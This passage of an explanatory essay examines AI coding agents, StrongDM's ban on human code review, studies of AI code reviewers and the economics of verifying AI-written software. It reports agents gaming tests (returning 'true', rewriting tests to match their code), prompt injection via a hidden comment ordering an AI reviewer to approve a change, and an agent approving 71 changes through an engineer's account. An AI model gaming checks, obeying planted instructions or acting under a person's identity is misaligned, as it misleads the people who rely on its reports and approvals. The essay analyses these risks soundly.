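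This criticism is a little severe, because the account does describe Codex operating the application to test its changes. Lopopolo said in later interviews that agents also test the main features and that a human checks before a release. But none of these accounts reports how many bugs reached users, and the million lines and 1,500 pull requests don't show how well the code worked.

Böckeler later called checking software's behaviour "the elephant in the room" in *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026). People who give their agents a lot of freedom mostly rely on AI-written tests and some manual testing, and she doesn't think the AI-written tests are good enough yet. She adds that no check can establish correctness if people didn't clearly specify what they wanted. For example, a harness could keep every file of the bill splitter under 350 lines even if nobody had decided who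 pays the odd cent.

She also doubted that natural language would replace programming languages as the level at which people work. OpenAI's team had made its agents more reliable by limiting what they could generate, using fixed layers and strict boundaries. Böckeler wondered whether standard program structures like these, which teams could pick along with a ready-made harness, might become the next level of abstraction instead. She was less hopeful about old applications, since adding such checks to messy code could produce more alerts than anyone could deal with.

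An informal experiment supports her view that the constraints mattered. To test Symphony under load, its creator had agents build a simple to-do application in a repository that had not been specially prepared. The agents repeatedly broke one another's work and had trouble setting up a working environment to run the program.

Lopopolo also warned that other teams shouldn't expect the same results without a similar investment. His team had the advantage of starting with an empty repository, and it was building a desktop application, not a service that has to run without interruption. Agents still needed a lot of help with new product ideas and the hardest reorganisations of existing code. The team doesn't yet know where human judgment is most useful, how its methods will change as models improve, or whether the program's structure will hold together over several years. The oldest code in the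 repository was about five months old when Lopopolo wrote this.

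## StrongDM's ban on human review, and the arguments about it

OpenAI's engineers rarely read Codex's code, though they were allowed to. A three-person team at StrongDM, which sells software for controlling who can use a company's systems, prohibited human review. Justin McCarthy, StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer, started the team with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan in July 2025. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) states the team's two rules, which are that people must not write the code and must not review it.

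The ban on writing code began as a hunch in the team's first hour. McCarthy had noticed in late 2024 that agents working on long tasks no longer accumulated errors until the program failed. Simon Willison (2026), who visited the team in October 2025, recalled in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that the team's program managed people's permissions across several connected services. He called security software the last thing one would expect people to build from unreviewed code.

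### What replaces reading the code

The agents didn't get far until the team added tests, and then took shortcuts. A function containing only `return true` passes any narrow test whose right answer is "true". Adding more tests of the usual kind didn't solve this, because an agent with write access to the tests can change them to match its code.

The team turned to what it calls scenarios. A scenario describes a user's task from start to finish, and the team often stores it outside the code, where the agents writing the program can't see it. Machine-learning researchers similarly hold back some of their data to check that a model hasn't just memorised the rest. One scenario for the bill splitter might be that three friends split $100.00, the restaurant refunds the bill, and everyone gets back what they paid. This would expose the cent that the Go function loses, if somebody thought to test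 refunds and the judge counted a missing cent as a failure.

The judge is a language model. The team measures "satisfaction", the share of observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. McCarthy preferred this to a pass-or-fail result because much of the team's software contains AI agents, so the same scenario can turn out differently each time.

Suppose the friends run each of 50 scenarios 20 times, and only the refund scenario fails, but it fails every time. Satisfaction is 980/1,000, or 98%. A program that fails at random in 2% of runs gets the same score, although its failures affect users differently. An average is especially risky for software that controls permissions. If one scenario tests whether a former employee's access is removed, a failure there could matter more than hundreds of successes elsewhere. The team can look at scenarios one by one, but McCarthy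 didn't say what score the team considers good enough.

Many scenarios involve outside services, which limit how often a program may contact them. The team had agents build working copies, which it calls digital twins, of six of these services, including Slack, Google Drive and the login service Okta. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour on the copies and test failures that would be dangerous to cause on the real services.

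As Willison understood it, the agents built each twin mainly from the service's public documentation. A twin could therefore contain the same misreading as the program it tests, and the error wouldn't show up until the program connected to the real Slack. Taylor's remedy was to make the twins work with popular client libraries, the code that other programs already use to communicate with the real services. Because the team's agents hadn't written these libraries, compatibility with them was an independent check on the twins.

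Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* raises another objection, based on the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Hiding the scenarios makes cheating harder, but agents that keep revising a program until its score rises can still end up fitting it to the scenarios and the judge's preferences rather than to what users need.

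### A thousand dollars a day

McCarthy also said a team has "room for improvement" if it hasn't spent at least $1,000 per engineer on tokens that day. At that rate, tokens would cost $250,000 a year per engineer over 250 working days, or $365,000 if agents run every day, including weekends.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of American software developers at about $133,000 in May 2024. The lower figure is 1.9 times that. An engineer who meets the benchmark would cost about 2.9 times as much as one who uses no AI, and would have to produce 2.9 times as much for the company to break even. Including benefits and payroll taxes would lower the ratio somewhat. The company that He and colleagues studied, whose developers doubled their output, spent $856 per developer in all of April 2026.

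Willison found the method far less interesting at $20,000 a month per engineer, and hoped people could make it work for much less. The benchmark is also a minimum spend, so a team that follows it wouldn't save money when models get cheaper. Terkowitz (2026) called token use a deeply flawed measure in a memo to Amazon's developers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, and warned that making it a target could raise costs. Terkowitz added that token use has so far correlated well with results that matter.

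Little public evidence exists about StrongDM's results. The team had working demonstrations within three months. In February 2026 it released cxdb, a system of about 32,000 lines of code that stores agents' conversations, and Attractor, a coding agent that it published as three specification files with no code. McCarthy's post contains no defect counts, satisfaction scores or comparison with another team.

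The sale of StrongDM doesn't settle the matter either. Delinea (2026), a larger company in the same business, agreed to buy StrongDM three weeks before McCarthy's post and completed the purchase on 5 March. Delinea gave StrongDM's access-control technology as its reason for the purchase.

### The case against mandatory review

Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, thinks most organisations should stop requiring people to review code. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) draws on existing studies rather than new data. He starts from the purposes of review that Bacchelli and Bird found at Microsoft, and argues that agents can serve all of them at lower cost.

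An agent looking for defects can read the whole file, the tests and the history of each function, and it can also run the program. Agents can also enforce a team's standards, and they can spread knowledge by writing an explanation of each change. Monperrus lists awareness of colleagues' changes as another purpose of review, but doesn't argue separately that agents can serve it.

The tests by Yang and colleagues support Monperrus on severe bugs, but not on code that would be hard to maintain.

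Monperrus then argues that having agents write code and requiring people to review it is a dead end. Agents write more than people can read, so the queue grows. Reviewers approve changes because the code looks right and the tests pass, and the company gets an appearance of safety with little actual checking. The claim about the queue fits the company that doubled its output, where about a third of changes got no human review.

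The part about safety is less convincing as an argument about AI. Monperrus cites earlier work at Microsoft that found reviewers rarely caught deep errors in code written by people. If reviewers rarely caught those errors, companies had other good reasons for keeping review, and those may still apply.

The last step in the argument is the claim that review now costs more than it is worth. Monperrus says developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their hours on review and cites the study of Google, but the 3.2 hours a week reported there are 8% of a 40-hour week. Monperrus doesn't estimate what the reviews are worth. Suppose a review takes 20 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, and in one change out of 200 the engineer catches a serious bug that every agent missed. Catching each of these bugs costs about $6,700, which is too much for the bill splitter but well worth paying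 for a bank's payment system. The calculation supports dropping review for some code, which is close to what Monperrus recommends in practice, but it can't show that review costs more than it is worth for most code.

### Whether people give up on reviewing agents

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that human review of agents' code became more common in public projects on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen close to the 14% that is usual for changes written by people. If mandatory human review of agents' code is as unstable as Monperrus says, that share should have risen as people abandoned review.

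However, in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who had examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

The counts published by Duma and colleagues also suggest that people haven't given up reviewing agents' code. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, people reviewed 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of each other's. These rates are far below those in the other study, which covered different projects and only merged changes, but in both studies people reviewed agents' work about as often as each other's.

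Open-source maintainers can leave a pull request waiting for months. A company that has told its engineers to double their output can't easily do that, so Monperrus's prediction may hold in such companies even if it fails elsewhere.

### What developers do with AI reviewers' comments

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI agents as reviewers in 278,790 conversations from 300 open-source projects. Both can suggest replacement code that the developer can accept directly. Developers adopted 56.5% of people's suggestions and 16.6% of the agents'. The agents made many more suggestions, so these rates don't show how many from each group were adopted.

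| Reviewer | Suggestions | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25,673 | about 14,500 | about 11,200 |
| AI agents | 88,011 | about 14,600 | about 73,400 |

The agents contributed as many adopted changes as the people did, but for each one they also made five suggestions that developers didn't adopt. Zhong and colleagues looked at 383 of the unadopted suggestions. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of them. In another 24.0%, the developer fixed the code in a different way, so the agent may have been right about the problem.

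*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analysed 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in Python projects. It counted the comments that developers had marked as resolved, which they can do without changing any code, simply to close the discussion. Developers had resolved 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. Zhong and colleagues found lower rates using a stricter measure, changes to the code itself. The code changed after 24.5% of the conversations that an agent had started about human-written code, compared with 47.6% when a person had started the conversation.

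Some unresolved comments were still useful. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 that developers had answered. In 114, the developer had accepted the comment but never marked it resolved. In 67 the agent was wrong, and in 112 it flagged something the developers had done on purpose. For example, one agent reported that an alert took too long to disappear, and the developer replied that this was intended.

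Those 112 cases are hard to handle in a process without people, because the reviewing agent lacked information about what the developers wanted. Another agent can reject the reviewing agent's comment, as Codex learned to do at OpenAI, but it needs that information too. However, the conversations that Zhong and colleagues studied ended in November 2025, and AI reviewers have since become much better at finding bugs.

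### Blind spots that models share

A second reader is useful mainly because two people tend to overlook different things. If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may miss the same problem twice. Let m be the share of bugs that each of two reviewers misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if both miss exactly the same bugs. The share that gets past both is

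`m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)`

The best model that Yang and colleagues tested missed 28.1% of known bugs. Adding an equally good second reviewer would reduce this to 7.9% if the two reviewers' misses were unrelated. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, together they would miss 18.0%, and if the correlation were 1, the second reviewer would catch no additional bugs.

Monperrus accepts the objection and proposes using several agents, based on different models, that must agree before a change is accepted. Models that specialise in security would do the security checks. This should help, since different models make different choices more often than one model does on repeated attempts. It isn't yet common practice. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 872 of them the same agent wrote and reviewed the code.

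Human reviewers can also catch bugs that models miss. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the original reviewers had caught about 36% of those the best model missed. A typical reviewer would probably catch a smaller share, since half the bugs were included in the test because a reviewer had found them.

StrongDM's scenarios can catch errors that every reader has missed, because they run the program. Their weak point is the model that judges the results. If it accepts $99.99 as a reasonable refund for $100.00, it will pass the bill splitter on every run.

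Unlike human reviewers, AI reviewers are also vulnerable to prompt injection. Someone can hide an instruction in a code comment, such as an order to approve the change, and the reviewing agent may follow it. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has fully solved this problem. It is most serious in open-source projects, where strangers can submit code, yet Monperrus expects agents to help the overworked maintainers of those projects.

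### Who would still understand the code

Monperrus argues that an explanation an agent writes on request spreads knowledge better than a busy colleague's hurried remarks. It would be easier to get, but reviewers also learn by asking. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, 31% of people's comments on each other's code were requests for clarification, while more than 95% of the agents' comments reported defects or proposed improvements. Some suggestions from people also included project-specific knowledge, such as which existing file to copy from. Developers adopted 75.8% of these, a higher rate than for any other kind of suggestion.

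Agarwal, Miller and colleagues used language models to help sort 3,100 blog posts and forum threads about code review, and built a theory from the causes and effects that programmers described. Part of the theory is a vicious circle in which reviewers with too much to read start to skim, so they understand less of the program and become worse at reviewing the next change. One programmer wrote, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it". The theory needs testing because it is based on opinions, and the researchers warn that AI may have written some of the posts.

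Monperrus concedes that teams would lose some informal conversation without review, and recommends pair programming and mentoring to make up for it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people who did best on the quiz had let AI write the code and then made sure they understood it. Programmers therefore have other ways to learn how a program works, but these also take time, and a team that dropped review to save time might drop them too.

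The Stanford essay calls this the greatest risk of StrongDM's method. The agents' code may well be better than people's, but when it fails, perhaps nobody will know why or how to fix it. Agents could fix it themselves, as they do on OpenAI's team. The risk is greatest when the agents can't fix a bug, because the people who would then have to fix it stopped reading the code long ago.

### Who answers for code that nobody read

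If an access-control program lets in an intruder because of an error that no person saw, the customer might blame the engineers who designed the process, the company that made the model, or the company that sold the program. The Stanford essay argues that existing law doesn't settle which of them is responsible, because it assumes somebody looked at the work.

This may overstate the difficulty. A customer would ordinarily make a claim against the seller, who chose to release the program whether or not anyone had read it. The essay's points about disclosure and contracts are stronger. A seller could truthfully tell a customer that agents wrote the software, other agents tested it, and the satisfaction score was high enough, but no industry standard defines a sufficient score. Meanwhile, the contracts still contain the disclaimers companies used when people reviewed the code. The essay suggests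 that a confident seller could offer a warranty tied to its scores or scenarios, although insurers cannot yet price one.

Monperrus argues that ethical questions belong in the requirements and in monitoring after release, and that review of individual changes was never the right place to settle them. But Monperrus would keep human approval for regulated code, where the law may require a named person to be accountable.

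A name on an approval is only useful if the person knew what they were approving. At the London startup that Manji described, an agent had approved 71 changes through Manji's account. Delinea, StrongDM's new owner, now offers a partial solution with the security-key maker Yubico. It sells "human-gated deployment" for AI software factories, in which a physical key proves that a verified person authorised an important action. With such a key, the startup could have told which approvals were really Manji's, but not whether Manji had read the code.

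### Rules that require a person

Unlike StrongDM, some organisations have added human review, though the best-known example is disputed. Amazon's shop went down for some customers in early March 2026, and more than 22,000 people reported problems. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) says the Financial Times then reported on an internal email in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, said that more senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

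Amazon denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer wrong advice based on an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) added that the Financial Times had seen two versions of a briefing for the meeting about the outages. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but this mention was deleted before the meeting. Stricter review of AI-written code wouldn't have prevented the incident Amazon described, since a person acted on the bad advice.

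NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a broader measure at Amazon. For 90 days, engineers would need two reviews for each change to 335 critical systems and would have to document the change before releasing it. As NDTV describes it, the rule applies whether or not anyone used AI, so it is compatible with Amazon's denial.

Open-source projects have been more explicit. The Linux distribution Gentoo banned AI-generated contributions in 2024. The Linux kernel's guidelines allow them, but make the submitter responsible for reviewing all the code, and only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies the right to contribute it. The kernel's approach is more typical. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how people review agents' pull requests, cites research finding that projects generally permit AI help but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability. It also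 cites evidence that projects with a policy have more disclosure and longer review discussions, though this could be because projects that already took review seriously were the first to adopt policies.

In the accounts that Agarwal, Miller and colleagues collected, programmers said that requiring human approval for every change slowed them down, while requiring it only for risky changes let the rest through faster. Somebody then has to decide which changes are risky. Monperrus would leave much of this to the agents and involve people only in changes that agents flag as uncertain, major architectural decisions, critical code in regulated systems, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen.

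Changes of that last kind are the hardest to pick out. If the three friends have agreed to take turns paying the odd cent but never told the agent, it has no reason to flag a change that always charges the cent to Anna. Under the rule reported at Amazon, people have to review every change to the 335 systems, including those that look routine, so the review doesn't depend on an agent noticing such things.

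## Why more code has not meant as many more releases

A company can produce and approve far more code without giving its customers much more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. AI tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by as much as 180%, but the number of releases (packaged versions of a program) rose by only about 30%.

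### From lines of code to releases

The researchers combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's internal data on who used GitHub Copilot. They looked separately at autocomplete, which suggests code while a developer types; agents that work while the developer supervises; and agents that work on a task unsupervised and then submit a pull request.

The study compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. Developers who seem not to use AI today would make a poor comparison group because they may be using it in ways that leave no public trace. People also tend to try new tools when they are busy, so each developer in the comparison group had to have opened a pull request on the matching date.

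The table shows the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Unsupervised agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | none possible |

The 180% is the sum of the three figures for commits, and the 30% is the sum of the two for releases. The unsupervised agents couldn't publish releases, so it is fairer to leave out their commits too, which gives about 145% more commits and 30% more releases. Nobody observed the same developers through all three stages. The autocomplete figures come from people who adopted Copilot in 2022, and the others from people who adopted agents in 2025.

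The figures are also averages of each developer's own percentage change, which gives occasional programmers a lot of weight. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but total commits grow by only 11%. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. A company with mostly very active developers should therefore expect a smaller increase than the headline figure.

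Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for two tools without AI to check whether they were just measuring busy periods. Developers who bought a GitHub Pro subscription had a burst of activity that soon faded. Those who started using Docker, the container software, settled at about 23% more commits. Docker may make people more productive, but even if the whole 23% came from busy periods, it would explain only a small part of the effect of agents.

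### Complements and substitutes

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, as with buses and taxis. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, as with left and right shoes. If code and human checking were close substitutes, a large increase in code could make up for a shortage of reviewers.

The elasticity of substitution measures where two inputs lie between these extremes. It is the percentage by which their ratio changes when their relative price changes by 1%. Demirer and colleagues estimated it at 0.25. At that value, if the price of code relative to checking halves, a company will use only about 19% more code for each hour of checking (2^0.25 ≈ 1.19).

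The paper's abstract describes the 0.25 as an elasticity between AI and human effort. In the model, software passes through six stages (lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases), and the elasticity more specifically relates the output of one stage to the effort that the next stage adds. That effort includes design and coordination as well as review.

A simplified version with one stage shows how strong a limit this is. Suppose code and checking matter equally, and both start at 1:

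`output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × checking^(−3))^(−1/3)`

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If code doubles and checking stays the same, output is (1/16 + 1/2)^(−1/3), or about 1.21, a gain of 21%. If code grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero and output approaches (1/2)^(−1/3), or about 1.26, a gain of 26%.

Other elasticities give very different answers.

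| Elasticity | Output if code doubles | Output with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | no gain | no gain |
| 0.25 | +21% | +26% |
| 0.5 | +33% | +100% |
| 1 | +41% | no limit |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | +50% | no limit |

### How well the estimate fits

The example uses equal weights for simplicity, but Demirer and colleagues' best estimate of the weight on the previous stage's output is 0.75. With that weight, doubling one stage's output raises the next stage's by 43%, and unlimited output raises it by 59%. But a release is five stages beyond a line of code, and the gain shrinks at each stage.

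They chose both numbers to fit the autocomplete results, because autocomplete directly helps only with writing lines. Applying the formula five times, starting from the measured 228% increase in lines, gives these predictions.

| Stage | Predicted increase | Measured increase |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

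The same calculation predicts 9.5% more releases with unlimited lines of code, instead of 9.1%. By this estimate, autocomplete had already produced nearly all the extra releases that faster typing could. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, so they must have helped with later stages too, for example by summarising changes for reviewers. Demirer and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes over more of those stages.

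The estimate of 0.25 is still rough. It rests on two numbers fitted to five results from 2022, and assumes that every stage works the same way. The model also holds human effort at each stage fixed, but a developer who spends less time writing code can spend more time checking it. Demirer and colleagues call their production function highly stylised and the evidence suggestive.

### Whether anyone wanted more releases

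The formula has only two inputs, so anything else that holds back releases will look like scarce human effort. Weak demand is one possibility. If the bill splitter already does everything the three friends want, they have no reason to release a new version, however easily an agent could write one. Some public projects are experiments that nobody intends to release. And a release with ten improvements counts the same as one with two, so the number of releases could understate what users received.

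App stores provide some evidence about demand. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026. On Google Play, the number of new apps partly recovered after a long decline.

Use of new apps didn't rise as much as the number released. Demirer and colleagues added up the downloads (or ratings, for Apple) that each month's new apps received in their first three months. Between 2024 and 2025, the totals were roughly flat for Apple and Google Play but fell for Chrome, as they had before agents arrived. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

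The researchers take this rising share as evidence that the extra apps didn't help people find something that suited them better. That goes too far, because the number of apps that find an audience can grow even as their share falls. If 40,000 apps a month became 80,000, and the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200.

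Limited capacity to check code can't easily explain why people ignore apps that have already been published. The new apps may be worse, perhaps because their makers didn't test and improve them enough, or people may have no more time and attention for apps. Demirer and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. They also note that people may take a while to discover new apps, and that the data leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

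### What happened inside 718 companies

Company records are better suited to showing whether scarce checking or weak demand is limiting releases. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Their data covered code, task lists and calendars for about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. It came from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing the work of engineering teams.

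After firms adopted agents, their developers added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. These effects are smaller than those on GitHub, partly because Chen and Stratton counted everyone at a firm that adopted agents, including people who didn't use them. They then measured output by the number of tasks and larger projects that the firms marked as finished. Both rose slightly, but the increases could be due to chance, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than 12%. The tasks hadn't become noticeably longer, so a shift to bigger tasks doesn't explain the result.

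After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, drew more comments, and led to revisions more often. Weak demand alone does not easily explain this, because reviewers at a firm that had run out of things worth building should have had time to spare. The tasks were also on the firms' own lists, so somebody had presumably asked for them. Weak demand may still matter in some firms, but review was a constraint in this sample.

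He and colleagues found no extra rounds of revision for AI-written code at the company where the load per reviewer doubled. But that company let more changes through without human review, which is one way to keep review from delaying output.

### Adding automated checkers

If automated review increases the capacity for checking, the limit in the simplified formula changes. The table again uses equal weights for code and checking.

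| Checking capacity | Output if code doubles | Output with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | +21% | +26% |
| 25% more | +46% | +57% |
| 50% more | +68% | +89% |
| Doubled | +100% | +152% |

Once the amount of code has doubled, raising checking capacity by a quarter increases output more than any further increase in code would. So companies that have bought coding agents may gain more from better tests and review tools than from faster agents.

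An AI reviewer increases a team's review capacity only when people can safely do less checking per change, so the number of changes it looks at is a poor measure of that capacity. If a person still reads every change just as carefully afterwards, the AI reviewer may catch more bugs, but the team can't handle more changes. If its comments are often wrong, people also have to spend time sorting through them.

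In Demirer and colleagues' model, each hour of human review covers a certain amount of AI output, and more reliable output lets people cover more of it per hour. If the output at one stage needs no review, people no longer limit that stage, but they can still limit the next one. For example, even if an agent's pull requests were perfect, people might still have to decide which features belong in the next release.

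### Three ways to divide the work

The same reasoning helps compare jobs in which people mainly review, mainly specify, or only handle exceptions. Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and agents write all the code instantly. A reviewer spends 10 minutes prompting for each change and 50 minutes checking it. A specifier spends 50 minutes on requirements and acceptance tests for each change and 10 minutes looking at the results. Each completes 40 changes a week, and faster agents would not raise that number.

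The reviewer and the specifier benefit from different tools. If AI halves checking time, the reviewer reaches about 69 changes a week and the specifier about 44. If it halves specifying time instead, the specifier reaches about 69 and the reviewer about 44. OpenAI's engineers couldn't have read all the code their agents wrote, so they moved most of their effort into requirements and automatic checks. They therefore had less to gain from an assistant that speeds up reading.

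An engineer who handles only exceptions can oversee far more changes. If 12% of changes need an hour of the engineer's time and the rest need none, that is about 333 changes in a 40-hour week. Nobody looks at 293 of them, and if 1% of those have a problem that the agents failed to flag, about three faulty changes go out every week.

Few organisations seem to be near that point. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. If each of those changes took an hour and the other 12% took no time, an engineer could handle about 45 changes in a 40-hour week instead of 40. The 88% includes both changes that people partly wrote and changes for which they only directed an agent, so it doesn't show whether people were mainly specifying or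 reviewing.

Google also reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress in October. By late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His account suggests that the October figures may soon be out of date. It is consistent with the 88%, since an agent can save a lot of time on a change that a person still steers.

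In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), an MIT Sloan article, Demirer recommends that companies reorganise around the slow stages by making teams smaller and moving the people this frees to work such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. He also suggests using AI to cut the red tape around approvals. That would help where an approval is a formality, but where it is the only check on the code, speeding it up may mean the code is checked less.

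### The price of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around a similar problem. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls quickly as AI improves, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time and experience. The difference creates what they call a measurability gap between the work agents can do and the work people can afford to check.

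Suppose a change to a program costs $100 to write and $50 to check. If an agent cuts the cost of writing to $5, the total falls from $150 to $55, and checking rises from a third of the total to 91%. Halving the cost of writing again would save $2.50, while halving the cost of checking would save $25. Skipping the check also becomes more tempting, because it would save nearly all of the remaining cost.

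Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink. In their "Missing Junior Loop", AI takes over the routine work that used to give beginners experience, so fewer people become experts who can verify what AI does. In the "Codifier's Curse", experts who write down their judgment help automate their own jobs. OpenAI's engineers did something like this when they turned their recurring review complaints into automatic checks, though this freed them to work on other things.

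Verifying software probably takes less effort than the theory implies. Programs can run millions of tests, and AI reviewers have been improving quickly. Verification still takes a lot of effort when the right answer exists only in somebody's head, as with the friends' agreement about who pays the odd cent.

### Hiring of junior and senior developers

If checking is scarce and experienced people do it best, we would expect companies to want more senior developers and fewer juniors. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a pattern like this in US payroll records (*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2025). By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had held up or grown.

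Interest rates also rose in those years, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, which may have hurt beginners most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same companies and still found that young people in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen behind. This makes a general slump at particular companies a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out other reasons for employers to avoid inexperienced programmers.

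*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses résumés and job postings from about 285,000 US firms in many industries. Firms that began recruiting people to introduce generative AI then employed fewer juniors than other firms, mainly because they hired fewer rather than dismissed more. Senior employment didn't fall in the same way.

Chen and Stratton's data runs to March 2026 and shows no significant effect of AI agents on employment. It rules out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total employment, but it doesn't rule out a fall of up to 13.8% among engineers. Total employment can also stay the same while the mix of jobs changes. If a company with 20 junior and 80 senior developers loses four juniors and gains four seniors, it still has 100 developers but a fifth fewer juniors.

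None of these studies shows that a shortage of reviewers caused the shift. Companies may instead be hiring fewer juniors because agents now do the small coding tasks that juniors used to get. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether the firms where reviews slowed most also hired more senior developers.
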